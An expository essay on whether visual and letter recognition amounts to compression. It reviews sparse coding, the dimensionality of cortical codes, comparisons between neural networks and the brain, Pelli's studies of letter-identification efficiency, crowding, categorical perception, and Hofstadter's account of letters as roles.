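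A code like this is called sparse. Suppose it has 1,000 units, of which exactly 10 are active at a time. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so the code can convey about 78 bits. A dense code can convey as much with 78 on-off units, but about 39 are active at any moment. The sparse code uses about thirteen times as many units but has only about a quarter as many active at once. Spikes use energy, so reducing activity can be worth the extra units, and it fits Barlow's original aim of using few spikes.

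According to the review *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, sparse coding explains which angles and stripe widths V1 cells respond to. Some early models produced only edge detectors, which were less varied than the cells of real cats and monkeys, but Rehn and Sommer reproduced the variety by limiting the number of active units instead of their average activity. Other researchers worried that V1 looked sparse only because experimenters showed animals simple stripes and bars, but Vinje and Gallant found that natural viewing made its activity even sparser. However, several recent studies of mice and monkeys found V1 activity to be neither sparse nor low-dimensional. Sparse coding seems to explain what the cells respond to better than how many of them fire.

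In *Redundancy Reduction Revisited* (2001), Barlow wrote that his original hypothesis had overemphasized compression and saving neurons but had been right about the importance of redundancy. An animal can use regularities to learn what usually occurs together, and therefore what is surprising. On this view, the brain should find and use the regularities that a file compressor would remove.

### Untangling

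Extra neurons can also make categories easier to separate. *Untangling Invariant Object Recognition* (2007), by James DiCarlo and David Cox, treats this separation as the central problem of object recognition. The activity of all the ganglion cells in one eye can be described as a single point in a space with about a million axes, one for each cell. When a 7 shifts, tilts or grows, the point moves, and all the possible views of the 7 together form a curved surface. The views of a 1 form another. DiCarlo and Cox compared such surfaces to crumpled sheets of paper pressed together. They proposed that successive areas of the visual pathway gradually flatten the surfaces and pull them apart, until a weighted sum of neural activity can separate them. A single later neuron could plausibly calculate that sum.

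An image of two pixels shows how this can work without discarding anything. Each pixel is either light (1) or dark (−1), and the task is to tell whether there is an edge between them. The images (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have an edge, while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) don't. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two pixels separates the two kinds, because each kind occupies opposite corners of a square. Adding a third number, the product of the two pixels, solves the problem. The product is −1 for both images with an edge and 1 for both without, so a simple threshold separates them. The code now has three numbers instead of two and still contains the complete image, but the category is easier to read off. Reversible networks do the same on a large scale.

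Recordings from monkeys suggest that the visual pathway keeps much more information than naming an object requires. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) compared V4, an area midway along the pathway, with the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, near its end. They used weighted sums of neural activity to estimate an object's position, size and pose as well as its category. All of these were easier to estimate from IT than from V4. This must mean that the information is in a more usable form in IT, not that IT receives extra information about the object's position. Still, if the pathway stripped away everything except the category, position would have been harder to estimate from IT.

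### How many dimensions the cortex uses

Untangling can occur with either more or fewer dimensions, so the number of dimensions has to be measured. The response of 10,000 neurons to each picture an animal sees is a point in a space with 10,000 axes. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If ten directions account for nearly all the variation, ten numbers describe each response almost completely, however many neurons there are.

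In 2019, Stringer and colleagues reported recordings from about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 as the mice viewed 2,800 natural pictures twice each. They counted only variation that recurred on the second showing. When they ranked directions by how much of this variation each held, the amount along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n. By that rule, directions 11 to 100 together hold about as much variation as directions 101 to 1,000 or directions 1,001 to 10,000, so there is no point after which the rest is negligible.

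Stringer and colleagues explained the rule as a compromise. If all directions varied equally, the neurons would use their full capacity, but two almost identical pictures could produce completely different activity. To avoid this, the variation has to fall at least as fast as 1/n, and mouse V1 seemed to be right at the limit. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) proved that a large population of neurons withstands noise even beyond that limit, and instead derived the rule from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency.

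Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, questioned the 1/n rule. Noise can tilt the estimated directions away from the true ones, and in simulations where they knew the right answer, the original method made the variation appear to fall too slowly. They reanalysed the mouse recordings with a method that avoids this bias. The variation fell slowly at first and then faster, with an exponent of about 1.2, compared with 1 in the 1/n rule. At an exponent of 1.2, each tenfold range of directions (such as 11 to 100) holds about 63% as much variation as the range before. Ten directions held about 30% of the total. In the version published in 2025, they describe the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested.

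The number of dimensions is still not very low. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* estimates about 150 for the same recordings, using a method that also allows for curved surfaces. The estimate was only about 15 for a random 32 of the pictures, so it depends heavily on how varied the pictures are. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports the 1/n pattern in macaques too, but from only 166 neurons and with the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticised.

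Michael Bonner's group at Johns Hopkins University has argued that the human brain uses high-dimensional codes for vision. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed scans of eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 natural pictures. The scans used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, to measure blocks of brain 1.8 millimetres wide. The researchers kept only variation that recurred when a person saw the same picture again, and checked it on pictures they had not used to find the directions of variation. The variation declined smoothly, with no cut-off, across almost 10,000 directions.

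Gauthaman and colleagues compared V1 with V2, V3 and V4, the next areas along the pathway. This comparison is the most direct test of whether the brain compresses an image stage by stage. The pattern hardly changed, apart from a slight difference in slope, and they concluded that dimensionality neither shrinks nor grows across these areas. It may still change in later areas that support more complex thought. The researchers could also match more than a hundred directions between people after rotating each person's data to fit the others', but only about ten when they lined up the brains by anatomy alone.

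The importance of the long tail of small variations is harder to judge. In one subject, the variation along the nth direction fell roughly as 1/n^1.6, and the other subjects were very similar. That exponent depends on the method and isn't comparable with the mouse figures. But if it held exactly, the first ten directions would contain about 82% of the variation, and everything after the thousandth about 1%. Small variations can still be important, but the smooth decline doesn't show that the brain uses them. Gauthaman and colleagues also found a similar decline, about ten times weaker, in a frontal region that isn't specifically visual.

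Their method also counts only straight directions. Rotating a 7 on the page moves its image along a curve that bends through many directions, although one number, the angle, describes the whole movement. The researchers acknowledge that a curved description of the human data might therefore need far fewer dimensions.

### Networks that predict the cortex

Researchers also use artificial networks to find out which kind of code resembles the brain's. They show the same pictures to a network and an animal, find the weighted sums of the network's values that best predict each neuron's response, and test those sums on new pictures.

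Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, did this for 568 network layers, using recordings from macaque IT and human brain scans. They measured the effective dimensionality of each layer as

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variation along direction i. Two directions with equal variation give an ED of 2. If one has nine times as much as the other, the ED is 100/82, or about 1.2. Many researchers had expected the best models of the brain to be those that compress pictures into few dimensions. Instead, layers with a higher ED predicted cortical responses better. They were also better at learning new categories, which agrees with Hui and colleagues' finding that collapsed networks do worse on new tasks.

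However, the method favours layers with many dimensions, because the weighted sums then have more dimensions to combine. Such a layer can predict a neuron well even if most of its dimensions have no counterpart in the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner's own simulations show this effect. Testing on new pictures guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage.

Chen and Bonner (2025) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with different starting weights, designs and training tasks. Most dimensions were specific to one network. The minority that nearly all the networks shared were the easiest to predict from human brain scans. Cutting a network down to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain.

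But Gauthaman and colleagues had found that a standard measure of such similarity responds only to the few dimensions that vary most, so it would barely change if the others were lost. Chen and Bonner's result is better evidence for a shared set of dimensions than for a code with few dimensions. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but those matched the brain much less well. The match therefore seems to come largely from learning about natural images, and depends surprisingly little on a network's design or task.

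In the group's newest work, *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built a network of 11 layers that each expand their input and then compress it. Each layer first applies a fixed set of edge filters to its whole input, which multiplies the number of channels. It then keeps only the combinations of channels that vary most across natural pictures. The network learns these combinations from 10,000 unlabeled pictures.

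To test whether the results meant anything to people, Passi and colleagues showed volunteers a group of pictures that had all strongly raised, or all strongly lowered, the activity of one channel in the last layer, and asked which of two other groups it resembled. The volunteers were right 87% of the time, compared with 68% when the pictures were grouped by the same network untrained and 96% when they were grouped by a network trained on a million labelled photographs. When only the last layer had learned, they were right 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

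The procedure also helped to predict human brain responses when pictures were scarce. A network that learned this way from 1,000 pictures, and then from their labels, did better than one that learned from the labels alone. With 10,000 pictures the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence that compression can help a system learn to see from little experience. But the network drops whatever varies least, even if it matters, so a small mark that distinguishes two letters could be among the first things it drops.

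### Ten bits per second

At any moment, people act on very little of the information that the visual cortex keeps. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words per minute, or 2 per second. At 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Each character carries only 1 bit because English is very predictable, and typists slow down sharply when copying random letters.

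Slow fingers are not the main reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for a wide range of activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
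| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The figures for reading and recognising objects are several times higher than the headline figure of 10 bits per second, but still tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that enter the eye. Zheng and Meister divide the billion by ten and suggest that the ratio, 100 million, may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

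The comparison exaggerates the puzzle because its two figures measure different things. The figure of a billion is what the cones could transmit, much as 6,272 bits is the space available for storing a digit. A natural scene contains far less information, because neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. The figure of ten includes only differences that matter to the task. How hard someone presses a key matters when playing the piano, but in typing, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key adds information and pressing the same key harder does not.

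Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. Including them would give a far higher rate, though Sauerbrei found the case for conscious tasks strong. The objection seriously limits any claim about the whole brain but matters little for reading or naming objects.

Zheng and Meister also answer the objection that people seem to take in a whole scene in vivid detail at a single glance. They call this an illusion, since sharpness and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from where the eyes are pointing. People rarely notice because they see detail wherever they choose to look. Zheng and Meister also argue that unconscious learning adds little information. Raising kittens among vertical stripes partly rewired their visual cortex, but narrowing the range of angles they saw from 180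 degrees to about 40 conveys only about 2 bits, or log₂(180/40).

A slow rate of behaviour is compatible with a high-dimensional visual cortex. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles rich sensory and motor signals, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits that control behaviour. If they are right, most of the reduction to a small code happens after the early visual areas, and the task determines which bits get through. How this reduction happens is unclear. In an interview with The Transmitter, they said nobody has a useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, needs about a billion neurons if it receives so few bits.

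### Gibson's objection

All this research treats seeing as processing an image that the eye sends to the brain. The psychologist James Gibson rejected that starting point, most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). He thought signals and codes were the wrong terms for perception, because nobody inside the head looks at the image on the retina and nobody sends the light from a table as a message. Light reflected from surfaces already has a structure that depends on what those surfaces are like. As animals move, they pick up the features of this structure that stay constant, which Gibson called invariants.

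A ball flying straight at someone's face is a good example. Let θ be the angle that the ball takes up in the person's view, and θ′ the rate at which that angle grows. For small angles and a steady speed, the time left until the ball arrives is

θ / θ′

A ball 20 centimetres wide, 10 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second spans an angle of 0.02 radians at the eye, and this angle grows by 0.01 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 2 seconds, which is the time until the ball arrives. A person can use this ratio to duck in time without working out the ball's size, distance or speed, and without storing a picture of it.

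David Marr, who helped found the computational study of vision, replied in *Vision* (1982). He thought Gibson was right to ask what in the light is informative, but had greatly underestimated how hard it is to detect invariants. Some part of the visual system has to process information by finding the edges of the ball, following them over time and comparing the two quantities.

The ratio also loses information, because a ball twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast gives the same 2 seconds. Picking up an invariant means giving one response to many different inputs, as Dubois and colleagues' class index does. Gibson's account therefore conflicts with the idea that the brain makes a short description from which it could rebuild the image, but not with the idea that recognition maps many inputs to one response.

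He was also right that the input is more than a single image. A digit classifier gets one fixed grid of 784 grey levels. A person who can't read a digit can tilt the page or bring it closer, and how the image changes is further evidence about what is on the paper.

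## How people identify single letters

In letter recognition experiments, a volunteer usually sees a still letter for a moment, often faint, noisy or partly hidden, and has to name it. If all 26 letters are equally common, the answer contains 4.7 bits, about as little as a digit classifier's output. People's mistakes are more informative because they depend on which parts of the image people use.

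Mistakes alone don't prove that people compress the image in any useful sense, because every system with limited capacity loses information. A good compressor loses details that are predictable or that matter least to the task, while a system that is merely limited may lose details the task requires.

### Pandemonium

In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed one of the first detailed models of how a machine might recognise patterns such as letters. Its units, which he called demons, work in four groups. The first group holds the image. Each unit in the second responds to one feature, such as a short straight line or a curve. Each unit in the third stands for a letter and responds more strongly when more of that letter's features are present. The fourth group is a single unit that picks the letter with the strongest response.

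When the letter is an R, the detectors for a vertical stroke, a closed loop and a diagonal leg all respond. All three count towards R but only two count towards P, so the model identifies the letter as R. If a smudge hides the leg, the two letters score equally, and P becomes the most likely mistake. The model learns by changing how much each feature counts towards each letter, much as training adjusts the last layer of a digit classifier. After training on several hundred letters, an early version with about 30 features identified nearly 90% of new letters correctly.

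Psychologists made letters hard to see and tabulated people's answers in confusion matrices. The mistakes generally fitted the feature model, but such tables mix errors of seeing with guesses. Grainger, Rey and Dufau wrote in *Letter perception* (2008) that a consensus had formed around features while key evidence was still lacking. A list of features also leaves out how they are arranged. For example, T, L and a plus sign each consist of one horizontal and one vertical stroke.

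### Measuring efficiency

In 2006, Denis Pelli and three colleagues published a more direct test. They briefly showed people letters in visual noise, which looks like television static, and measured the lowest contrast at which people could identify them. The scripts included English, Arabic, Armenian, Chinese, Devanagari and Hebrew, and the volunteers were aged 3 to 68.

Some letters are harder than others for any observer, so Pelli's group compared people with an "ideal observer", a program that stores the exact shape of every letter, compares each one with the noisy image pixel by pixel, and chooses the closest match. No method could make fewer errors in such noise. The program is essentially a nearest-neighbour method with perfect examples, and it compresses nothing before choosing.

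Efficiency is the share of the person's signal energy that the ideal observer would need to do equally well. Energy is proportional to the square of contrast, so

efficiency = (ideal observer's threshold contrast / person's threshold contrast)²

If the ideal observer needs a contrast of 3% and a person needs 10%, the person's efficiency is (3/10)², or 9%.

People's efficiency depended mainly on the complexity of the letters, which Pelli's group measured as the perimeter squared, divided by the area of ink. A solid square scores 16, and a bar ten times as long as it is wide scores 48. Efficiency hardly depended on people's age, their years of reading, how long they saw the letter, or how far it was from the centre of their gaze. Volunteers who practised an unfamiliar alphabet became as efficient as fluent readers within 3,000 trials.

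Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, combined these results with others for words of up to 17 letters. For complexity K, the best fit was

efficiency = 6.6 × K^−0.92

A letter in Courier, a typewriter font, has a complexity of about 100, which gives an efficiency of 9.5%. A word of ten such letters has a complexity of 1,000, and efficiency falls to about 1.1%. The line relating efficiency to complexity fits 13 traditional fonts and alphabets well, from Braille to the ornate script Künstler, but it doesn't fit plain disks or random checkerboards.

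An exponent close to −1 is to be expected if people detect each feature separately. The ideal observer adds up the evidence from the whole letter before deciding, so it needs the same total energy however many features the letter has. If each feature has to be visible on its own, a letter with twice as many features needs twice the energy, and efficiency halves.

Researchers estimate how many features people need by comparing the contrast needed to notice that a letter is present with the contrast needed to name it. Noticing a letter takes only one detected feature, while naming it usually takes several. In a standard model, the expected number of detected features grows roughly as contrast to the power 3.5. If naming a letter takes 1.75 times as much contrast as noticing it, people detect about seven times as many features (1.75^3.5) when they can name it. The ratio between the two thresholds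 was surprisingly constant across alphabets, and Pelli's group concluded that people identify a letter from about seven features.

Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 128 letters, so they could be a compact code for an alphabet. The number stays about the same for scripts whose letters are ten times as complex, as expected if the code only has to distinguish letters within a set of similar size. But to get to this code, people ignore most of the evidence in a complex letter. The ideal observer does far better because it keeps every pixel until it decides which letter it is seeing.

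The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because the ideal observer knows the font and size in advance. Human vision has to handle letters in many styles and positions, and people may do worse on this test because of that flexibility, which the test doesn't require.

### Detecting features and combining them

The waste could come from reducing each feature to a yes or no. Suchow and Pelli (2013), in *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object*, tested this with artificial letters made of small striped patches. At each of nine places, a letter could have a patch tilting left, a patch tilting right, both or neither, which makes 18 possible features. Each alphabet had eight letters.

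They split the task into two steps and had a program do one or the other. In one version, the program decided which patches were present, and the volunteer named the letter from those decisions. In another, the volunteer judged the 18 possible patches one at a time, and the program worked out the letter.

| Who detects the patches | Who combines them | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | About 50% |
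| Program | Person | 15% |
| Person | Program | 2.1% |

(The human figures are for volunteers who had completed 1,000 trials.)

Being forced to take two steps roughly halved the program's efficiency but made no difference to people's, which suggests that people take two steps anyway. In separate simulations, Suchow and Pelli found that the best two-step strategy had an efficiency of at least 65%, whatever the number of parts. Reducing each feature to one bit therefore loses fairly little efficiency. People lose much more by detecting faint features badly, and some by combining features badly, perhaps because they can use only about seven features.

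A program with equally small codes did far better than people, which is evidence against blaming human inefficiency on a small code. People can also combine some kinds of evidence well. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli had volunteers read and hear the same word at once, both in noise. From their fits, one can calculate that people combined the two senses with about 84% of the efficiency of a perfect combiner. The corresponding figure for two adjacent letters is about 54%. Their survey of other experiments suggests that people combine evidence well when it seems to come from one object, but badly when it seems to come from several.

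### The parts people rely on

Daniel Fiset and colleagues looked for the features people use to identify letters in *Features for Identification of Uppercase and Lowercase Letters* (2008). They used a technique called Bubbles, which shows a letter through randomly placed holes. Over many trials, they compared how often people were right when a given spot was visible and when it was hidden. If people identify a C 70% of the time with the tip of its upper arm visible and 50% of the time with it hidden, the tip helps them recognize the letter. Fiset and colleagues tested capital and lowercase Arial letters at five levels of detail, from fine lines to coarse blobs.

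The most important features were the places where strokes end, followed by horizontal lines. The end of a stroke is tiny, but it can distinguish letters that otherwise look alike, such as C and O. In a later experiment, four people each identified 26,000 capital letters, with different parts of each letter shown at different moments. The same two features mattered most, and people didn't take in all the features of a letter at once.

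An ideal observer, a program given the same glimpses, relied on different parts of the letters than people did. It made most use of vertical lines and curves that open upwards, according to *Why C is not G*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2008 study. If people had developed the best possible code for the alphabet, their preferences should have been closer to the program's. Fiset and colleagues suggest that people rely so much on stroke endings partly because they are useful and partly because human vision has a strong natural tendency to register them. Readers seem to have adapted general-purpose features, which help to separate objects of all kinds, to a task for which they aren't ideal.

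### Crowding

A letter that someone can easily read out of the corner of their eye may become unreadable when other letters are next to it. People can still see that there are strokes, but they can't tell which letter each stroke belongs to. Psychologists call this crowding.

Neighbours interfere with a letter if they are closer to it than about half its distance from the centre of gaze. At 4 degrees from the centre, a letter needs about 2 degrees of clearance, and at 10 degrees about 5. Pelli and Tillman (2008), in *The uncrowded window of object recognition*, pointed out that this critical distance is always about 6 millimetres on the surface of V1. The cortex maps the visual field roughly logarithmically, so the points at 4 and 6 degrees are as far apart there as the points at 10 and 15.

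Bernard and Chung (2011), in *The dependence of crowding on flanker complexity*, found that when neighbouring letters resembled the target, people made more errors and more often reported a neighbour instead. More complex neighbours also caused more errors, but only up to a certain level of complexity. These mistakes suggest that people detect the letters' features and then combine the wrong ones.

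Ruth Rosenholtz and her colleagues explain crowding as a kind of compression. In their model, peripheral vision divides the scene into overlapping patches that grow larger further from the centre of gaze. For each patch it keeps only summary statistics, such as how much contrast occurs at each angle and how often one angle occurs near another. It does not keep exact positions. In a review of peripheral vision, Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner (2011) trace the underlying idea to Jerome Lettvin and Béla Julesz, who thought people see peripheral shapes as texture.

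To test the model, Rosenholtz's group took a patch containing several letters, measured its statistics, and generated new images that had the same statistics but were otherwise random. These images show recognisable strokes in impossible letters. Volunteers looked straight at these images and tried to identify the original letter. The letters they found hard were generally also hard to identify in the corner of the eye.

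If the model is right, crowding loses information because different arrangements of letters produce the same statistics. These statistics are a sensible summary of grass or gravel, where nobody needs the position of each blade or stone. In text, they discard the arrangement of strokes that a reader needs, and people compensate by moving their eyes.

The main objection is that adding neighbours sometimes helps. Michael Herzog's group asked people to judge a small offset between two vertical lines in peripheral vision. A square around the lines made this much harder, but adding a row of squares on either side made it easier again. If the visual system simply averaged everything in a fixed patch, more clutter should never help. The squares seem to form a group separate from the lines, so grouping must affect what gets mixed together.

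### Better discrimination near a boundary

Closing the top of a 4 in equal steps would turn it into a 9, and at some point people would stop calling it a 4. In many experiments with sounds, colours and shapes, people tell two neighbouring steps apart more easily near the boundary between two categories than well inside either one, even when the physical difference is the same. This is called categorical perception.

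Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive it from efficient learning. Let p(x) be the probability that a figure at step x is a 9, and p′(x) the rate at which that probability changes. The sensitivity of the category to a small change in the figure is

F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / ( p(x) [1 − p(x)] )

This is a form of Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in one quantity alters the probabilities of another. A second quantity, F_net(x), does the same for the responses of the network or brain, and depends on how noisy they are. When noise is low, the information about the category that the noise destroys is roughly proportional to the average of

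F_cat(x) / F_net(x)

The most efficient way to preserve information about the category is therefore to make the responses most sensitive where F_cat is largest. For a standard S-shaped curve, F_cat is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 0.5, and about 25 times smaller, 0.0099, where the figure is 99% certain to be a 9. The smallest change an observer can detect depends on the square root of the sensitivity, so a network that matched F_cat exactly could detect changes five times smaller at the boundary than where the category is nearly certain.

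Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that minimising the average cross-entropy loss also maximises how much information the layer before the decision carries about the category. Ordinary training should therefore produce the same pattern in networks. They found it in networks trained on artificial data and on MNIST, where the network's sensitivity came to match that of the categories and was highest near the boundaries between digits. In earlier experiments they had seen the pattern build up from layer to layer. Unexpectedly, the theory predicts that sensitivity peaks slightly to one side of the boundary when one category varies more than the other.

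This is good evidence that people and networks can share a principle, because one calculation predicts the same distortion in both. That principle is to protect the category from noise, though, and it includes no reward for discarding other information in the image. As with neural collapse, lower sensitivity to slant doesn't mean that information about slant is lost, even though researchers often describe the pattern as "compression" within a category. The few relevant recordings from animals' brains agree with the theory.

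Some of the human effect may also come from naming. When Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff had volunteers read words aloud between seeing a colour and comparing it with others, the advantage at colour boundaries disappeared. People may partly compare the names they remember, which is compression in memory rather than in vision.

### Confusions and their cost

Near a boundary, what matters is the category. In other experiments each stimulus has its own name, and the interest lies in how quickly mistakes become rarer as stimuli become less alike. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the tendency to confuse two things falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. He measured this tendency by comparing mistakes with correct answers:

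G = √[ p(b|a) p(a|b) / ( p(a|a) p(b|b) ) ]

Here p(b|a) is the probability of answering b when the stimulus was a. If people mistake a 7 for a 1 in 4% of cases and a 1 for a 7 in 9%, and name each correctly 90% of the time, G is 0.06/0.9, or about 0.07.

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived the exponential from rate-distortion theory. Let d(a,b) be the cost of taking a for b. The best possible use of a limited number of bits gives

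p(b|a) = p(b) e^(s d(a,b)) / Z(a)

where p(b) is the overall frequency of answer b, s is a negative number that depends on the capacity, and Z(a) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into Shepard's formula cancels every p(b) and every Z(a). If correct answers cost nothing and the cost is the same in both directions, what remains is

G = e^(s d(a,b))

If G is 0.2 when the loss from an error is 1, it is 0.04 when the loss is 2 and 0.008 when the loss is 3. Shepard's law follows when the loss is the psychological distance.

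Sims fitted the model to nine published sets of confusions, including tastes, colours, line lengths, musical timbres and vibrations on the skin. The almost perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because he estimated the costs from the same confusions. Taking logarithms in the formula gives a set of costs that makes almost any confusion matrix optimal.

Sims treats three further predictions as the key test. The first concerns a classic experiment in which people identified spoken consonants at six levels of noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information that gets through but doesn't change the penalty for confusing any two consonants. The theory then predicts, without further fitting, how steeply confusions should fall at each noise level, and the data followed these predictions closely. This supports the idea that people make good use of a channel with limited capacity.

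The test of the second prediction comes closer to showing that people choose which information to lose. Volunteers identified the loudness of tones and earned points that they could exchange for money. When overestimates were penalized more than underestimates, the penalties that Sims inferred from the volunteers' mistakes were lopsided in the same way, and when the penalties were equal, the inferred ones were symmetrical. People evidently adapt their errors to the penalties. However, they may do so only when they answer, by naming a quieter tone whenever they are unsure, without hearing or encoding the tone any differently.

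For the third, Sims recorded how often the JPEG image format replaced one pixel value with another. He found the same exponential fall when he measured distance the way JPEG weights errors, which favours coarse patterns over fine ones. The law therefore applies to an artificial compressor as well as to people. JPEG has no categories and recognises nothing, so the exponential can't be a sign of recognition. We would expect it from any system that uses limited capacity well.

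### Remembering what was there

The difference between limited capacity and compression is easiest to see in memory, because experimenters can change how predictable the material is without changing how much there is. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, argue that human memory follows the same rules as engineered compressors. A system with limited capacity has to lose some information, but it can lose less if it knows which inputs are common, as Morse code saves time by giving E a single dot. It should also keep whatever the task requires. In their view, categories are one result, because a system that can't represent every state of the world separately has to treat some as the same.

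In one experiment by their group, volunteers had to remember drawings of plants whose leaves varied in width. Those who saw mostly medium widths gave more correct answers than those who saw all widths equally often. Compression predicts this, since clustered widths take fewer bits to record. But a simpler explanation could also account for it, since people with vague memories would do better by guessing near the middle.

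An experiment by Timothy Brady and colleagues (2009), which Bates and Jacobs also discuss, is more convincing. People memorised displays of several objects, each consisting of one coloured circle inside another. Without telling them, the experimenters made some pairs of colours more common than others. With eight equally common colours and no such pattern, an object takes 6 bits to encode. If the inner colour always determined the outer one, it would take 3 bits. The real correlations were weaker, but people remembered steadily more as they learned them, and their performance fell back to its starting level when the experimenters removed the correlations. Their capacity hadn't grown, so they must have been using the correlations. Other researchers have questioned whether people store a shorter code or use what they have learned to fill in gaps during recall.

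Memory for letters fits poorly with the idea that recognition automatically gives people a short code to store. Someone who knows an alphabet of 26 letters could remember each one as a label of 4.7 bits, while a newcomer would have to remember its shape, so on this idea learning the letters should greatly extend people's memory for them. After 3,000 trials with unfamiliar letters, Pelli's volunteers identified them as efficiently as fluent readers, but they could remember no longer a string of them than people who were seeing them for the first time.

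## Learning new characters from one example and reading distorted ones

Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting and can write it too. A digit classifier needs many examples of each digit and can't write any of them. This difference motivates the main rival to the view that recognition is compression. On the rival account, people recognise a character by working out which strokes the writer drew, in what order, and where they join. Researchers call programs that work this way generative models because they describe how an input was made and can produce new examples as well as label existing ones.

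### What makes an A an A

In 1982, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described Metafont, a system for designing typefaces with adjustable parameters. To demonstrate it, he printed a psalm in which 28 parameters changed slightly from one character to the next, so the type gradually shifted from an old-fashioned style with serifs to a modern one without. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (1982), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter worried that readers might wrongly conclude that a program with enough parameters, or "knobs," could produce every possible A.

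Hofstadter argued that no finite recipe produces all the A's and nothing else. A program can easily produce every A by printing all possible patterns of black and white dots, but it will also print every K and every picture of a frog. It's just as easy to write one that produces only A's, by moving a single crossbar up and down, but it will miss nearly all of them. Hofstadter compared this limit to Gödel's theorem, which implies that no consistent set of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic, though he called the comparison a metaphor and not a proof. Simple geometric rules fail as well. For example, the A in the typeface Stop seems to lack both features that people often suggest define an A, a closed top and an open bottom.

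Taken literally, the claim is too strong for images of a fixed size. A grid of 105 by 105 black or white dots has 2^11,025 possible patterns, so a finite list could in principle mark every pattern that a particular reader would call an A. The list would be impractically long, and it would need updating whenever a designer got readers to accept a new kind of A. A more defensible claim is that nobody could write down a short description of the category in advance. If so, the label "A" is a short code only because the reader already has a mapping from images to labels, and that mapping may be very long.

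The journal *Visible Language* reprinted Hofstadter's article in April 2026. In the accompanying editorial, *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, Zender (2026) remarked that many people would say nobody yet knows exactly what defines an A. Neural networks recognise A's very well, but their weights aren't a definition that a type designer could use.

### Fitting parts to roles

Hofstadter proposed that letters consist of roles, not shapes. A lowercase b, for example, has a "post" on the left and a "bowl" on the right. A part of a letter can fill a role if it passes enough of that role's tests, so a crossbar may slant or consist of two strokes and still count as a crossbar. Whether a shape counts as one letter also depends on how well it fits others. If the post of a T extends even slightly above the crossbar, the letter becomes a t.

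On this account, a reader also notes the quirks in how each part fills its role, which helps the reader recognise or design other letters in the same style. Hofstadter pointed out that these notes don't contain enough information to rebuild the letter, whereas a Metafont program does. Roles and quirks together therefore form a code that loses some of the image but keeps much more than the letter's name.

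Members of Hofstadter's research centre tested the idea on people. *Letter Perception* (McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone, 1994) used letters built from short line segments on a grid of 3 by 7 points. The grid allows only 56 segments, yet people had designed about 600 complete alphabets on it. Thirty-five volunteers each named about 500 of these letters and were right 84% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 90% for conventional letters and 69% for letters from six more stylised alphabets.

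If people compared letters segment by segment, they would mostly confuse the ones with similar patterns of segments. They often didn't:

| Pair | Close in their segments? | How often people confused them |
|---|---|---|
| e and s | Yes | 0.2% |
| c and o | Yes | 0.7% |
| m and n | Yes | 2.7% |
| g and q | Yes | 11.0% |
| n and r | No | 4.1% |
| i and l | No | 8.0% |
| u and v | No | 16.3% |

The role account explains the confusion of n with r fairly naturally. Both letters have a post on the left and an arm that arches from it to the right, and they differ only in how far down the arm comes.

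These results are strong evidence against simple template matching, but less clear evidence for roles. McGraw and his colleagues had predicted some of them, including that e and s would rarely be confused. But they had no independent measure of how similar two letters' roles are, so they could explain other confusions only after seeing them. They also acknowledged that the results fit any theory that treats closure as a feature, since closure distinguishes c from o.

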